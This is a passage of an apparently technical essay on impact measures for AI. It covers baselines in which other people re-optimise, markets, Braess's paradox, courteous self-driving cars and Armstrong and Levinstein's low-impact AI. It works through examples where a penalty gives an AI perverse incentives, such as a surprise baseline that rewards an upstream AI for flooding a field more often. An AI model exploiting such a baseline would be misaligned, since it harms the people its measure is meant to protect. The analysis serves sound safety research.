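Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 increase in the college tuition subsidy, using a model fitted to the United States of the mid-1980s. With wages fixed, college enrolment rose by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46%. More graduates would lower graduates' wages relative to other workers', and students who understand this have less reason to enrol. In the formula, 1 + b is about 0.09, so responses cancel about 91% of the direct effect.

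The size of the response depends on foresight. Enrolment changed little, even in the short run, when the simulated students anticipated the effect on wages, but the short-run increase was much closer to the fixed-wage figure when they had myopic expectations. A designer who re-optimises people's policies implicitly assumes that people anticipate such effects.

Whether letting people respond raises or lowers the measured impact also depends on how many people are affected. Heckman and colleagues calculated how college would affect the earnings of people who had not gone, ten years into their careers. With wages fixed, it would raise their earnings by about 31%. If everyone in the country went and wages adjusted, their earnings would fall by about 71%. For a person who was indifferent about going, the two methods gave the same answer, because a negligible number of extra students doesn't change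 wages. Holding the rest of the economy fixed is therefore reasonable for an AI that affects a handful of people, but may give the wrong sign for one that affects a whole labour market.

A larger subsidy of $5,000 also had effects in both directions, drawing an extra 2.5% of people into college but keeping out 0.3% who would otherwise have gone. It affected people whose choices didn't change too, through wages and taxes, so Heckman and colleagues warn against using them as a comparison group. By the same reasoning, people who never deal with an AI can be a poor guide to the idle branch if they trade in the same market as people who do.

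Experiments can also miss responses that work through prices. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, show that a standard randomised trial in a large market estimates only the direct effect, which is the difference between treated and untreated people at given market prices. The indirect effect comes from the price changes that the treatment causes. To find it, they work out how far the treatment pushes demand away from supply at the old price, how much a given price change narrows that gap, and how much prices affect the outcome.

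The first two steps reproduce the price effects in the two-seller market, although the theory behind them is meant for markets with many buyers and sellers. When the AI withdraws 4 units, demand exceeds supply by 4 at the old price. If only buyers respond, each increase of 1 in the price closes the gap by 1, so the price rises by 4. If the rival also supplies one more unit for each increase of 1, each increase closes the gap by 2, so the price rises by 2.

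Munro and colleagues propose measuring how people respond to prices by adding small random changes to the prices that individuals face, for instance through the fees on an online marketplace. The direct and indirect effects add up to a first-order approximation of the effect of treating everyone. A designer could use the same technique to estimate how a market would respond to an idle AI without switching the AI off, as long as people respond to large changes much as they do to small ones.

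### Effects on one person's welfare

For the rival, re-optimising made the measured harm larger. That was bound to happen. Let u(AI, x) be a person's welfare when they follow policy x, and let x₁ be their policy in the acting branch. Then

max u(idle, x) ≥ u(idle, x₁)

max u(idle, x) − u(act, x₁) ≥ u(idle, x₁) − u(act, x₁)

The first line is true because x₁ is one of the policies the person can choose from. The second line subtracts the same number from both sides, which leaves the harm with re-optimised policies on the left and the harm with fixed policies on the right. So letting one person re-optimise never lowers the measured harm the AI does to them. Benefit is harm with the sign reversed, so re-optimising never raises the measured benefit. This is why the AI's benefit to the farmer fell from 10 or 5 to 3.

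Letting people respond can even turn a measured benefit into a harm. Suppose an AI runs a noisy bus past someone's house. With the bus running, commuting is worth 5 to this person and working at home is worth 2, so they commute. Without the bus, waiting at the stop is worth 0 and working at home in peace is worth 7. If we hold the person's policy fixed, they would still wait at the stop without the bus, so we measure a benefit of 5. If we let them re-optimise, they would work at home instead, so we measure a harm of 2.

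The proof assumes that the person maximises the same thing the designer measures. If the designer measures health and the person cares mostly about taste, letting the person re-optimise can raise the AI's measured benefit instead of lowering it. Without an AI that cooks for them, someone might eat home-made soup if their policy is fixed and takeaway pizza if they re-optimise, and the AI looks better for their health when compared with the pizza. The proof also requires that the old policy remains available and that everyone else behaves the same way in both versions of the idle branch.

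Re-optimising the person's policy only in the branch where the AI stays idle can make a harmless AI look harmful, because the person's policy in the branch where it acts may be a poor one. Suppose someone overpays for broadband by $200 a year because they have never compared prices. Re-optimising gives them the cheapest contract in the idle branch only, so the designer blames the $200 loss on an AI that waters the garden. The designer can avoid this error by re-optimising the person's policy in both branches, or by modelling the same habits and mistakes in both.

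### Why the gap is small for small changes

If the AI changes what it does only slightly, fixing a person's policy barely affects their measured welfare. Let V(a) be the most welfare the person can get when the AI's activity is a, and let x*(a) be the policy that achieves it. By the chain rule,

V′(a) = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂x) · (dx*/da)

At the best policy, ∂u/∂x is 0, because otherwise a small adjustment to the policy would increase u. The second term therefore disappears, leaving only the direct effect. This result is called the envelope theorem. The person's policy does change, but a small change near the best policy hardly affects u.

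The derivation above assumes that the person can adjust their policy smoothly. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that the formula holds for any set of options, wherever V has a derivative. So it also covers someone choosing among a few distinct plans, except at kinks in V, where the person is about to switch plans. Just past a kink, the gap between fixing the policy and re-optimising it grows in proportion to the change.

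In the two-seller market, suppose the AI cuts its output from 4 to 4 − δ. The rival's profit rises by 4δ if it keeps selling 4 units, and by 4δ + δ²/4 if it re-optimises.

| AI's cut in output | Rival's gain, output fixed | Rival's gain, re-optimised | Gap as a share of the fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4025 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 4 (idles) | 16 | 20 | 25% |

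This protection covers only the re-optimiser's own welfare. If the AI cuts its output by δ, the price rises by δ with the rival fixed and by δ/2 with the rival re-optimising, so the two answers differ by a factor of two however small the cut. The answers also differ for the buyers, whose welfare the rival isn't trying to maximise. With a cut of 0.1, they lose 0.795 if the rival is fixed and about 0.399 if it re-optimises.

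How much the measured impact changes when people can respond depends partly on the baseline. The change is often small with stepwise inaction and large with inaction from the start. Many small comparisons that hold policies fixed can also approximate one large comparison with full re-optimisation, if people's policies are updated between them. For example, if the AI seller withdraws in forty steps of 0.1 and the rival re-optimises after each, the gains calculated with the rival's output fixed during each step add up to 19.9. A single comparison gives 16 with the rival's output fixed and 20 with full re-optimisation.

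### Several people responding at once

With a second human rival in the market, the three sellers each produce 3 units at a price of 3 and earn 9. If the AI idles and the rivals' outputs stay fixed, the price is 6 and each rival earns 18. If both rivals re-optimise, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Re-optimising therefore lowers the measured harm to each rival from 9 to 7, which the inequality rules out when only one person re-optimises.

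The inequality still applies to each rival separately. If one stays at 3 units, the other can earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. But when both expand, each lowers the price for the other, and their combined profit falls.

A road network discovered by the mathematician Dietrich Braess shows how much letting people respond can change the measured impact. In a standard version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes each. A link from A to B takes no time. Suppose an AI keeps this link closed with a barrier, and the link is open when the AI idles.

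With the barrier down, 2,000 drivers take each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If the AI idles and drivers keep to their routes, nobody uses the link and trips still take 65 minutes, so the measured impact is 0.

But a driver who tries the link needs only about 40 minutes, 20 on each narrow road. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. When m drivers use the link and the rest are split evenly between the old routes, a trip takes 40 + m/100 minutes by the link and 65 + m/200 by either old route. The link is faster by 25 − m/200 minutes, which is still 5 minutes when all 4,000 drivers use it. So everyone ends up on the link, and every trip takes 80 minutes, while going back to an old route would take 85.

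Letting all drivers re-optimise raises the measured benefit of the AI keeping the link closed from 0 to 15 minutes per driver. Letting only one driver respond gives a worse answer than letting all of them respond or none. Under Stavrianos's multi-agent POWER, which optimises one player's policy and fixes the rest, the barrier would appear to lengthen each driver's trip by about 25 minutes.

In *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Wolitzky (2022) explains that a new link can't make things worse for a planner who controls every route, because the planner can always keep the old routes. This is the same argument as the proof for one person. In this network, the planner would send 500 drivers along the link and cut the average trip from 65 minutes to 64.69. Drivers who choose separately overuse the link because each one ignores the delay they cause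 to others. Braess explains on a web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, that the result is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, since an equilibrium need not be an optimum.

Tolls can restore the guarantee for the average driver. Wolitzky shows that if drivers pay for the delay they cause at the planner's optimum, that optimum becomes an equilibrium. Here the toll on each narrow road would be worth 22.5 minutes. Every route then takes the equivalent of 90 minutes, including tolls, and 500 drivers use the link. The average travel time is 64.69 minutes, and society can share out the toll revenue.

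Even without tolls, when delays rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, letting drivers re-route can lengthen the average trip by at most a third over the fixed-route estimate. This is because equilibrium travel time is at most 4/3 of the planner's best, and fixed routes can't beat the planner. If delays rise much more steeply as a road fills up, there is no such limit.

Whether a link helps or hurts also depends on how busy the roads are. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the English translation of Braess's 1968 paper, solves a slightly different network for three volumes of traffic. Removing the link gives the following travel times.

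| Volume of traffic | Trip with link closed | Trip with link open | Effect of an AI that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 52 | Harm of 9 |
| 6 | 83 | 92 | Benefit of 9 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 | None |

If traffic keeps the routes it takes when the link is closed, the measured effect is 0 in all three cases. If routes can re-optimise, a designer would need to know the volume of traffic to get even the sign of the effect right.

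It is less clear how often this happens on real roads. Wolitzky describes the evidence as "mostly anecdotal". One well-known simulation suggests that closing Main Street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would speed up traffic to Boston, but he considers it debatable how convincing such simulations are.

In the 4,000-driver network, re-optimisation is harmless on average when few drivers do it but harmful when many do. Suppose only some drivers, drawn equally from the two old routes, find out that the barrier is up. The method for partly informed groups in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* gives the following times, in minutes.

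| Drivers who know | Their trip | Everyone else's trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.69 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.69 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Uninformed drivers lose as soon as anyone learns about the link, while informed drivers gain until there are 2,500 of them. An impact measure based on the average would count the barrier as a slight harm if fewer than 1,000 drivers would notice its absence, and as a benefit if more would.

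### Which branch supplies the fixed policies?

So far, the fixed policies have come from the acting branch. A designer could instead take the policies people would have in the idle branch and hold them fixed in the acting branch. The result of a post-policy intervention of the kind Hammond and colleagues describe therefore depends on whether the analyst starts with an acting AI and makes it idle, or with an idle AI and makes it act.

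In the two-seller market, the rival produces 4 units if the AI acts and 6 if it idles. The rival's profit in each combination is as follows.

| | AI sells 4 | AI idles | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps acting-branch output of 4 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Rival keeps idle-branch output of 6 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Rival re-optimises in each branch | 16 | 36 | 20 |

For one person who chooses the best policy in each branch, the re-optimised harm always lies between the two fixed-policy figures. The idle-branch policy does at least as well as the other policy when the AI idles, and no better when the AI acts. Using it in both branches therefore gives an upper limit on the re-optimised harm, and using the other policy in both gives a lower limit. A designer who knows both policies but can't re-optimise exactly can use these limits instead.

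With many people, the limits no longer hold. In the 4,000-driver network, carrying the acting-branch routes into the idle branch gives an impact of 0. Suppose instead that drivers carry their idle-branch policy into the acting branch, and that this policy is to head for the link at A and continue along the wide road if the barrier is down. All 4,000 reach A after 40 minutes and need another 45 to get to End. Their trips take 85 minutes with the barrier down and 80 without it, so the AI appears to cost every driver 5 minutes. When drivers re-optimise in each branch, the AI saves each of them 15 minutes.

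For small changes, the choice of branch matters much less. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) uses this by studying the effect of a policy reform at the moment it begins. The direct effect comes from changing the policy while holding the rule that allocates goods at its baseline, and the indirect effect comes from letting the market adjust while holding the population at its baseline. The two effects add up to the total because both are rates of change at the same starting point.

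For a large change, the separate effects of the AI's action and other agents' responses generally don't add up to the total effect. Starting from the acting branch of the two-seller market, the AI's withdrawal alone raises the rival's profit by 16. The rival's expansion from 4 units to 6 alone lowers it by 4, because the AI is still selling. These effects sum to 12, but the two changes together raise the rival's profit by 20. The remaining 8 comes from their interaction, since the rival's two extra units are worth much more once the AI has left. If the AI cuts its output by 0.1 units instead of 4, the interaction adds only 0.005.

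In practice, the designer's data may determine which branch supplies the policies. Records from before the AI arrived show how people behave without it, and records from afterward show how they behave around it. If the records showed only how much the rival sold, the designer would calculate a harm of 24 from the earlier records and 16 from the later ones, even though the market and formula are the same.

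## Does the choice change what the AI does?

Suppose the AI earns a task reward of 4 for pumping the farmer's field dry, and the designer subtracts the size of any change in the farmer's cost, whether up or down, compared with idling. Idling earns 0. The farmer's cost is zero while the pump runs, so pumping earns 4 minus what the farmer's cost would be if the AI idled.

| Farmer in the idle branch | Farmer's idle cost | AI's net reward for pumping, any change penalised | AI's net reward for pumping, only losses penalised |
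|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen actions | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Fixed policies, farmer hires a pump | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Re-optimised policies | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If the designer penalises any change, the AI pumps only when the farmer re-optimises. Under the other two assumptions it lets the field flood, because the measure counts the good that pumping would do as impact. Re-optimising shrinks the farmer's measured benefit, which lowers the AI's penalty for pumping.

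The table uses a penalty weight β of 1. The AI pumps if β is below 0.4 with frozen actions, 0.8 with fixed policies and 1.33 with re-optimised policies. If a designer set β to 0.3, the AI would pump whichever method was used, but it would also be penalised less for damage.

If the designer penalises only losses to the farmer, the AI pumps under all three assumptions, since pumping never leaves the farmer worse off. But a penalty on losses can still depend on how people behave in the idle branch. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for running the noisy bus past a commuter's house. With the commuter's policy fixed, the bus counts as a benefit and the AI runs it. If the commuter re-optimises, the bus counts as a harm of 2, so the AI stops it because running it would give a total of −1 after the penalty.

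### A car that counts inconvenience

Research on self-driving cars showed early on that the comparison world can change behaviour. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that cars which predict people's plans and then react to them tend to be timid. Newer cars took into account that people would respond to them, and started cutting people off and inching forward at crossings. The researchers added a penalty for inconveniencing a human driver.

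In their model, the human driver chooses the best response to the robot car's plan:

u_H* = the u_H that minimises C_H(u_R, u_H)

Here u_R and u_H are the planned steering and acceleration of the robot car and the human, and C_H is the human's cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a goal. The robot car knows C_H, so it can work out how the human would respond to each plan it considers. It then chooses the plan that minimises

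C_self + λ · max{0, C_H(u_R, u_H) − C_alt}

where C_self is the car's own cost, λ is the weight on courtesy and C_alt is the human's cost in an alternative world. Both drivers plan ten steps of 0.1 seconds ahead, carry out the first step and plan again.

When a self-driving car is modelled as the leader in a Stackelberg game, it chooses its path first and the human responds, which gives the car a lot of power over the human. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) objects that the human in this kind of model treats the car's future path as unchangeable and never tries to influence it. The human must also see or predict that path exactly, which is hardly realistic except over very short periods. The paper warns that these assumptions can make the car too aggressive.

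Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives for C_alt:

| Robot car in the alternative world | C_alt |
|---|---|
| Not there | Lowest C_H the human can reach alone |
| Fully helpful | Lowest C_H if both cars' plans serve the human |
| Keeps doing what it was just doing | Lowest C_H the human can reach given that the car does so |

The human re-plans in all three, but the robot car's default behaviour differs. They are therefore different versions of the idle AI, not assumptions about other people.

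The penalty has a floor of zero because, as the researchers note, people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The car therefore gets no bonus for making the human better off than in the alternative. This floor is the only reason the alternative affects the car's choice. Without it, C_alt would subtract the same number from every plan, and the best plan would stay the same.

If the alternative is a fully helpful car, the human can never do better than C_alt, so the floor makes no difference. The car then behaves as if its designer had added λ times the human's cost to the car's own. Sun and colleagues considered and rejected this simpler penalty because it penalises the car for costs the car didn't cause and might make it too conservative.

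### Lane changes and left turns

The simulations used a road at a tenth of real scale, with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. In one, the robot car moves into the human's lane while both drive at 0.85 metres per second. A selfish car cuts in with a small gap, and the human brakes. As λ increases, the car leaves a larger gap, until the human can keep a steady speed. When both start at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerates and cuts in, while a courteous one slows down and merges behind the human.

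In the left-turn simulation, the human is driving straight through a junction. A selfish car turns across the human's path immediately and forces the human to brake. A courteous car waits in the middle of the junction until the human has passed.

All three alternatives give the same C_alt in these cases, because the human would have driven on undisturbed in each. Only λ matters.

The researchers also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They took 153 recorded left lane changes from a motorway near Emeryville, California, used 100 to learn a cost function and kept 53 for testing. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable, assuming that lower-cost trajectories are exponentially more likely. They compared a version that used only selfish features (speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and distance to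 other cars) with one that added the courtesy term.

| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation from speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

The features have different units, so their weights don't show which one matters most. A better fit to the training data is also weak evidence, since an extra feature gives the method more freedom. The 53 new lane changes in the test data are more informative. Trajectories planned with the courtesy term were closer on average to what the human drivers did, and left more room for the driver behind. This suggests that human drivers are courteous, but it probably can't show which alternative those drivers have in mind, because the alternatives tend to agree in lane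 changes.

### A right turn, and a frozen human

The alternatives disagree when the human wants to turn right and the robot car is approaching from the left. If the robot car were absent or fully helpful, the human would turn at once. If it kept its speed, the human would have to slow down. In the simulation, the robot car brakes and lets the human turn under the first two alternatives. Under the third, it goes ahead of the human and isn't penalised for doing so, because the human would have had to wait anyway.

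Sun and colleagues never compare these results with those for a human whose plan is frozen, but an example with invented numbers shows what would happen. Suppose the human's cost is 0 for turning at once and 4 for waiting. The 4 consists of 3 for delay and braking and 1 for how close the robot car passes. The robot car's own cost is 0 for going first and 3 for yielding, and λ is 1. Yielding never incurs a penalty, so its total cost is always 3.

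| Alternative world | Human's cost there | Car's total for going first | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot car, human re-plans | 0 | 4 | Yields |
| Helpful car, human re-plans | 0 | 4 | Yields |
| Car keeps its course, human re-plans | 4 | 0 | Goes first |
| No robot car, human frozen | 3 | 1 | Goes first |
| Helpful car, human frozen | 3 | 1 | Goes first |
| Car keeps its course, human frozen | 4 | 0 | Goes first |

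If the car goes first, the human waits. Holding the human's plan fixed means that the human also waits in the comparison world, where the junction is empty. The delay therefore cancels out, leaving a penalty of only 1 for passing close by. Because the penalty leaves out most of the harm, a car that would otherwise yield goes first.

Holding the human to the plan they would follow if the robot car weren't there has the opposite effect. That plan is to turn at once, and the designer assumes the human will do so whatever the car does. On that assumption, going first would cause a crash, so even a selfish car yields. The older, timid cars chose their actions this way.

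A driver with a fixed policy of waiting for oncoming cars and otherwise turning would behave just like one who re-plans. Unlike the farmer, a driver who plans one second ahead has no time to prepare. A driver who knew the day before that there would be no robot cars might choose a different road, but this model leaves out that possibility.

*TerrainForge* (2026) gives an idea of how much freezing a driver can distort a measurement, though it changes the road rather than another car. It edits the shape of the road in recorded driving episodes and calculates how the gap between two cars changes, once with the front car responding to the new road and once with it moving as it did on the original flat road. In all 18 pairs of cars, the two estimates differ by more than half a metre at some point.

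### When the alternative is too generous

A car held to the high standard of a fully helpful car can do strange things. In another simulation by Sun and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the robot car's lane on a two-way road, so the car has to use the oncoming lane, where the human is driving. A courteous car waits for the human to pass. The researchers then added a third car behind the robot car that might also pull out in front of the human. With a high enough λ, the robot car backed up to block the third car until the human had passed.

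The robot car was courteous only to the human, and its penalty compared the outcome with a world where nothing got in the human's way. The penalty therefore included trouble that the third car would cause. If the comparison had been with a world without the robot car, in which the third car still pulled out, the robot car would have had no reason to block it. The researchers acknowledge that blocking the third car may not be practical on real roads.

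Wang, Ren and colleagues, in *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, changed the alternative to prevent this kind of excess. Their helpful car may use only motions that belong to a Nash equilibrium of the encounter, given what it can infer about the other driver's intentions. They tested the 2018 alternative and the new one at a junction, giving courtesy a heavy weight. When the two cars start at equal distances, the robot car yields under either alternative. When the robot car starts much closer, it brakes fully under the 2018 alternative and drives through under the new one.

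They argue that braking is irrational there because driving on would be better for the robot car even if the human sped up, and the human knows this and doesn't expect the car to stop. Their version limits what the AI could do in the alternative world but still lets the human respond. The car must also infer which equilibria the human has in mind, and a wrong inference would change the standard of courtesy.

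### Other measures of courtesy and influence

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, only a loss to the human counts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, kept the alternative without a robot car but counted any change in the other driver's behaviour. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the other driver's possible manoeuvres without the robot car, and P₁ the probabilities with it. The car's courtesy reward is

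exp(−Σ P₀ · log(P₀/P₁))

The reward is 1 if the robot car changes nothing, and it falls towards 0 as the two sets of probabilities, P₀ and P₁, move apart. If a designer held the other driver's behaviour fixed, P₀ and P₁ would be identical, and every manoeuvre would count as perfectly courteous.

In simulated encounters at a roundabout, a car optimising only this reward kept an average distance of 10.26 metres from the other car, compared with 8.74 for a selfish one. The encounters also took slightly less time, 4.38 seconds instead of 4.63. The measure doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so, like the unsigned penalty on the pump, it could discourage a car from helping.

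In *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*, Burger, Fischer and colleagues drop the alternative world and have the car minimise a weighted sum of its own cost and the human's, with weight α on the human's. At α = 0, the car changes lanes at once and forces a faster driver behind it to brake. At α = 0.5, it speeds up to reduce the disturbance, and at α = 0.99 it is overly cautious. Comparing against a fully helpful alternative also amounts to adding the human's cost, so this method is closer to the 2018 one than it looks.

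They also tried limiting how hard the human has to brake, to 2 metres per second squared in their example. The robot car then accelerated during the lane change to stay within the limit. Because this limit involves no comparison with an alternative world, it applies to all of the human's braking, including any for a red light. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) also avoids the question of what the human would otherwise have done, by penalising the collision risk the robot car perceives.

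Some recent work tries to predict or use people's responses. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) approximates an equilibrium by repeatedly working out each driver's best response while holding the other drivers' strategies fixed. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories* (2025) uses a leader-follower game in which human drivers can switch roles in response to the robot car, and the car plans its movements to change their intentions. An impact measure that held the human drivers' actions fixed would miss this car's main effect, which is its influence on those drivers.

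Recent research on route choice again holds other agents fixed. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, penalise each robot car for the travel time it adds to everyone else. To calculate this, they remove the car and rerun the day's traffic with every other vehicle's route and departure time fixed. The other vehicles can still drive faster if the road is clearer.

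One study simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, 40% of them self-driving cars. The table below compares travel times before and after the self-driving cars arrived.

| Robot cars' reward | Human drivers | Robot cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| With penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

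Doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and made the robot cars' result 1.3 points worse. The penalty can be negative, so a robot car gets credit for time it saves others. Human drivers' routes don't depend on what the robot car does. The rerun without the car therefore gives nearly the same result whichever route the car took, and subtracting that result hardly affects which route is best.

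The assumption about human drivers in the acting branch matters more. The human drivers learned their routes over 300 simulated days and then stopped learning, while the robot cars trained for another 10,000 days. Some real drivers would switch routes after months of delays, which could make the harm smaller or larger than 1.06%.

In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the AI with the traffic simulator's own driver instead of removing it. They use the comparison to evaluate language models as drivers, not to train them. The surrounding vehicles keep their policies and can react to either driver. The measure adds up delays without subtracting the time that other vehicles save. Fewer of the surrounding vehicles arrived in time with each of the nine models than with the simulator's driver.

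One of the most cautious models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no collisions and averaged only 11.4 kilometres per hour. In tasks with a single AI driver, it burdened surrounding traffic more than any of the other six models compared, mainly through delays and missed trips. If its impact had been measured against a car standing idle in the lane, the same slow driving might have counted as a benefit to everyone behind it.

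## What happens when people anticipate the AI's policy?

People who live alongside an AI learn what to expect from it and plan around it. A farmer who trusts the AI's pump doesn't buy one, and a pedestrian who knows that a car always brakes may step out in front of it. If a designer carries these plans over into the idle branch, the baseline meant for judging the AI's policy depends on that policy.

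Write π for the AI's policy, B(π) for the policies people choose when they expect π, and O for the outcome.

| | What the AI does | What people have prepared for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting branch | π | π | O(π, B(π)) |
| Surprise idling | Nothing | π | O(idle, B(π)) |
| Announced idling | Nothing | An idle AI | O(idle, B(idle)) |

Surprise idling is a post-policy intervention, and announced idling is a pre-policy one. Only the surprise baseline is circular, because the AI needs the baseline to choose π and the baseline depends on π. The AI can therefore change this baseline by choosing a different policy. The announced baseline stays the same whatever the AI does. With either baseline, the designer still has to predict B(π), because it is part of the acting branch.

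### A pump that runs only some of the time

Suppose the AI leaves its pump off in a fraction p of wet seasons, at random, and the farmer knows p. Installing a pump costs the farmer 3 every season. Hiring one whenever water appears costs 5p on average, and leaving the water costs 10p. The farmer therefore installs a pump when 5p exceeds 3, or p exceeds 0.6.

| p | Farmer's policy | Average cost in the acting branch | Cost, surprise idling | Cost, announced idling |
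|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hire if water appears | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Hire if water appears | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | Install | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Install | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the AI always pumped, leaving the water and hiring a pump were both best responses for the farmer. For any p above 0, leaving the water costs more than hiring a pump, so hiring one is the only best response.

Below 0.6, surprise idling costs the farmer 2 more than announced idling, because the farmer has relied on the AI. Above 0.6, the farmer runs their own pump and pays 3 every season, but would pay nothing if the AI pumped reliably. Comparing single seasons would not reveal this cost, because the farmer's pump is already running and one more idle season costs nothing extra. Comparing the policy with announced idling would not reveal it either, because a farmer with no help from the AI also pays 3. The cost comes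 from the policy as a whole, so the designer would have to compare the policy with a more reliable one.

The surprise baseline does worse with an AI that causes damage. Suppose that in a fraction p of seasons, a different AI upstream releases water onto a field that would otherwise stay dry. The farmer has the same options and costs as before.

| p | Farmer's average cost | Harm against surprise idling | Harm against announced idling |
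|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Once the AI floods the field often enough for the farmer to install a pump, the farmer pays 3 in both the acting branch and the surprise idle branch, so the measured harm falls to 0. Suppose the AI earns 1 for each season in which it releases water, and the designer subtracts the measured harm. With the surprise baseline, the AI gets −2 for releasing water half the time and 1 for releasing it always, so the penalty pushes it towards doing more damage. With announced idling as the baseline, releasing water every season earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the AI does best by never releasing any.

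### An AI that fails to switch on

People's expectations caused trouble in one of the earliest papers on impact measures. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, take as their baseline the world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they send the "on" signal along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. One of their penalties is

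R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a list of values for millions or billions of varied facts about the world, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices in Shanghai, and the maximum runs over all such lists. Many of these facts depend on what people do, so the penalty depends on what people would do if the signal failed.

The designers built the AI to use it, so they want ¬X to be very unlikely. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if something so improbable did happen, people would probably question their probability estimates, and would likely just try turning the AI on again. Either reaction spoils the baseline. People who think all their models are wrong may behave strangely, and the AI would then be free to cause equally strange effects. If people switch the AI on the next morning, the idle branch contains the same AI running one day late, and most of its long-term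 effects cancel out of the comparison.

Armstrong's remedy for this is to hide the rare failure behind a common one. The signal has to pass an extra stage first, which blocks it 1% of the time, before reaching the original one, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can see that the signal failed but not where. If ε is one in a million, the chance that the ordinary stage was responsible is

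0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 99.99%

so people assume an ordinary failure and stay calm. The AI still uses the rare failure as its baseline. Only the people need to be unable to tell the difference. And because a 1% failure is worth planning for, they may take out insurance, or commit themselves in advance to not simply trying again.

The people in this idle branch have prepared for an AI that works about 99% of the time, so the remedy produces a controlled form of surprise idling. A farmer facing a 1% risk expects to pay 0.05 a season for hired pumps and won't spend 3 on installing one. When the AI does idle, the farmer has to hire pumps for 5, so the measured impact is 5. Blocking the signal more often would not bring this down to 3, the answer when idling is announced. The farmer installs a pump only if the signal fails more than 60% of the time, and then pays 3 whether or not the AI starts,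 so the measured impact drops from 5 to 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest putting the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active. Any visible effect then comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence, because people who can't tell whether the AI is on will behave the same until its decisions reach them. This suits an AI that gives advice better than one that runs an irrigation pump, since a farmer can tell from a wet field that the AI is on.

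An adviser has to send messages, though, and a coherent message from the box would reveal that the AI is on. The owners therefore put something else in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector, to write a message if the AI stays off. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the selector would pick one at random. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The AI then compares the acting branch only with the idle branches in which the owners made the same announcement, one in a thousand of them. The owners are equally rich in both, so the effects of whatever they do with the money largely cancel out, leaving any other influence the AI has had.

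All these comparisons condition on ¬X, so they use the probabilities someone would hold after learning that the AI had failed to start. Another footnote in the paper mentions the alternative of supposing that something caused the failure, which is better if the designer cares about the consequences of X rather than what X is evidence for. Suppose storms cut the power to the AI's pump in 4 seasons out of 100, and the wire fails by chance in one more. Late hire costs the farmer 8 in a storm and 5 otherwise. Among seasons when the AI idles, the average cost is (4 × 8 + 1 × 5) / 5 = 7.4. If the designer instead switches the AI off in a season picked at random, the average is 0.04 × 8 + 0.96 × 5 = 5.12. The first average is 2.28 higher because storms are more common among the seasons when the AI idles than among all seasons.

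The two methods agree when the wire fails purely by chance, which is a good reason to use such a wire. But even when the analyst intervenes, people in the idle branch still see that the AI has failed when failure was very unlikely, and they react the same way whether the gas or the intervention caused it.

### What other drivers expected

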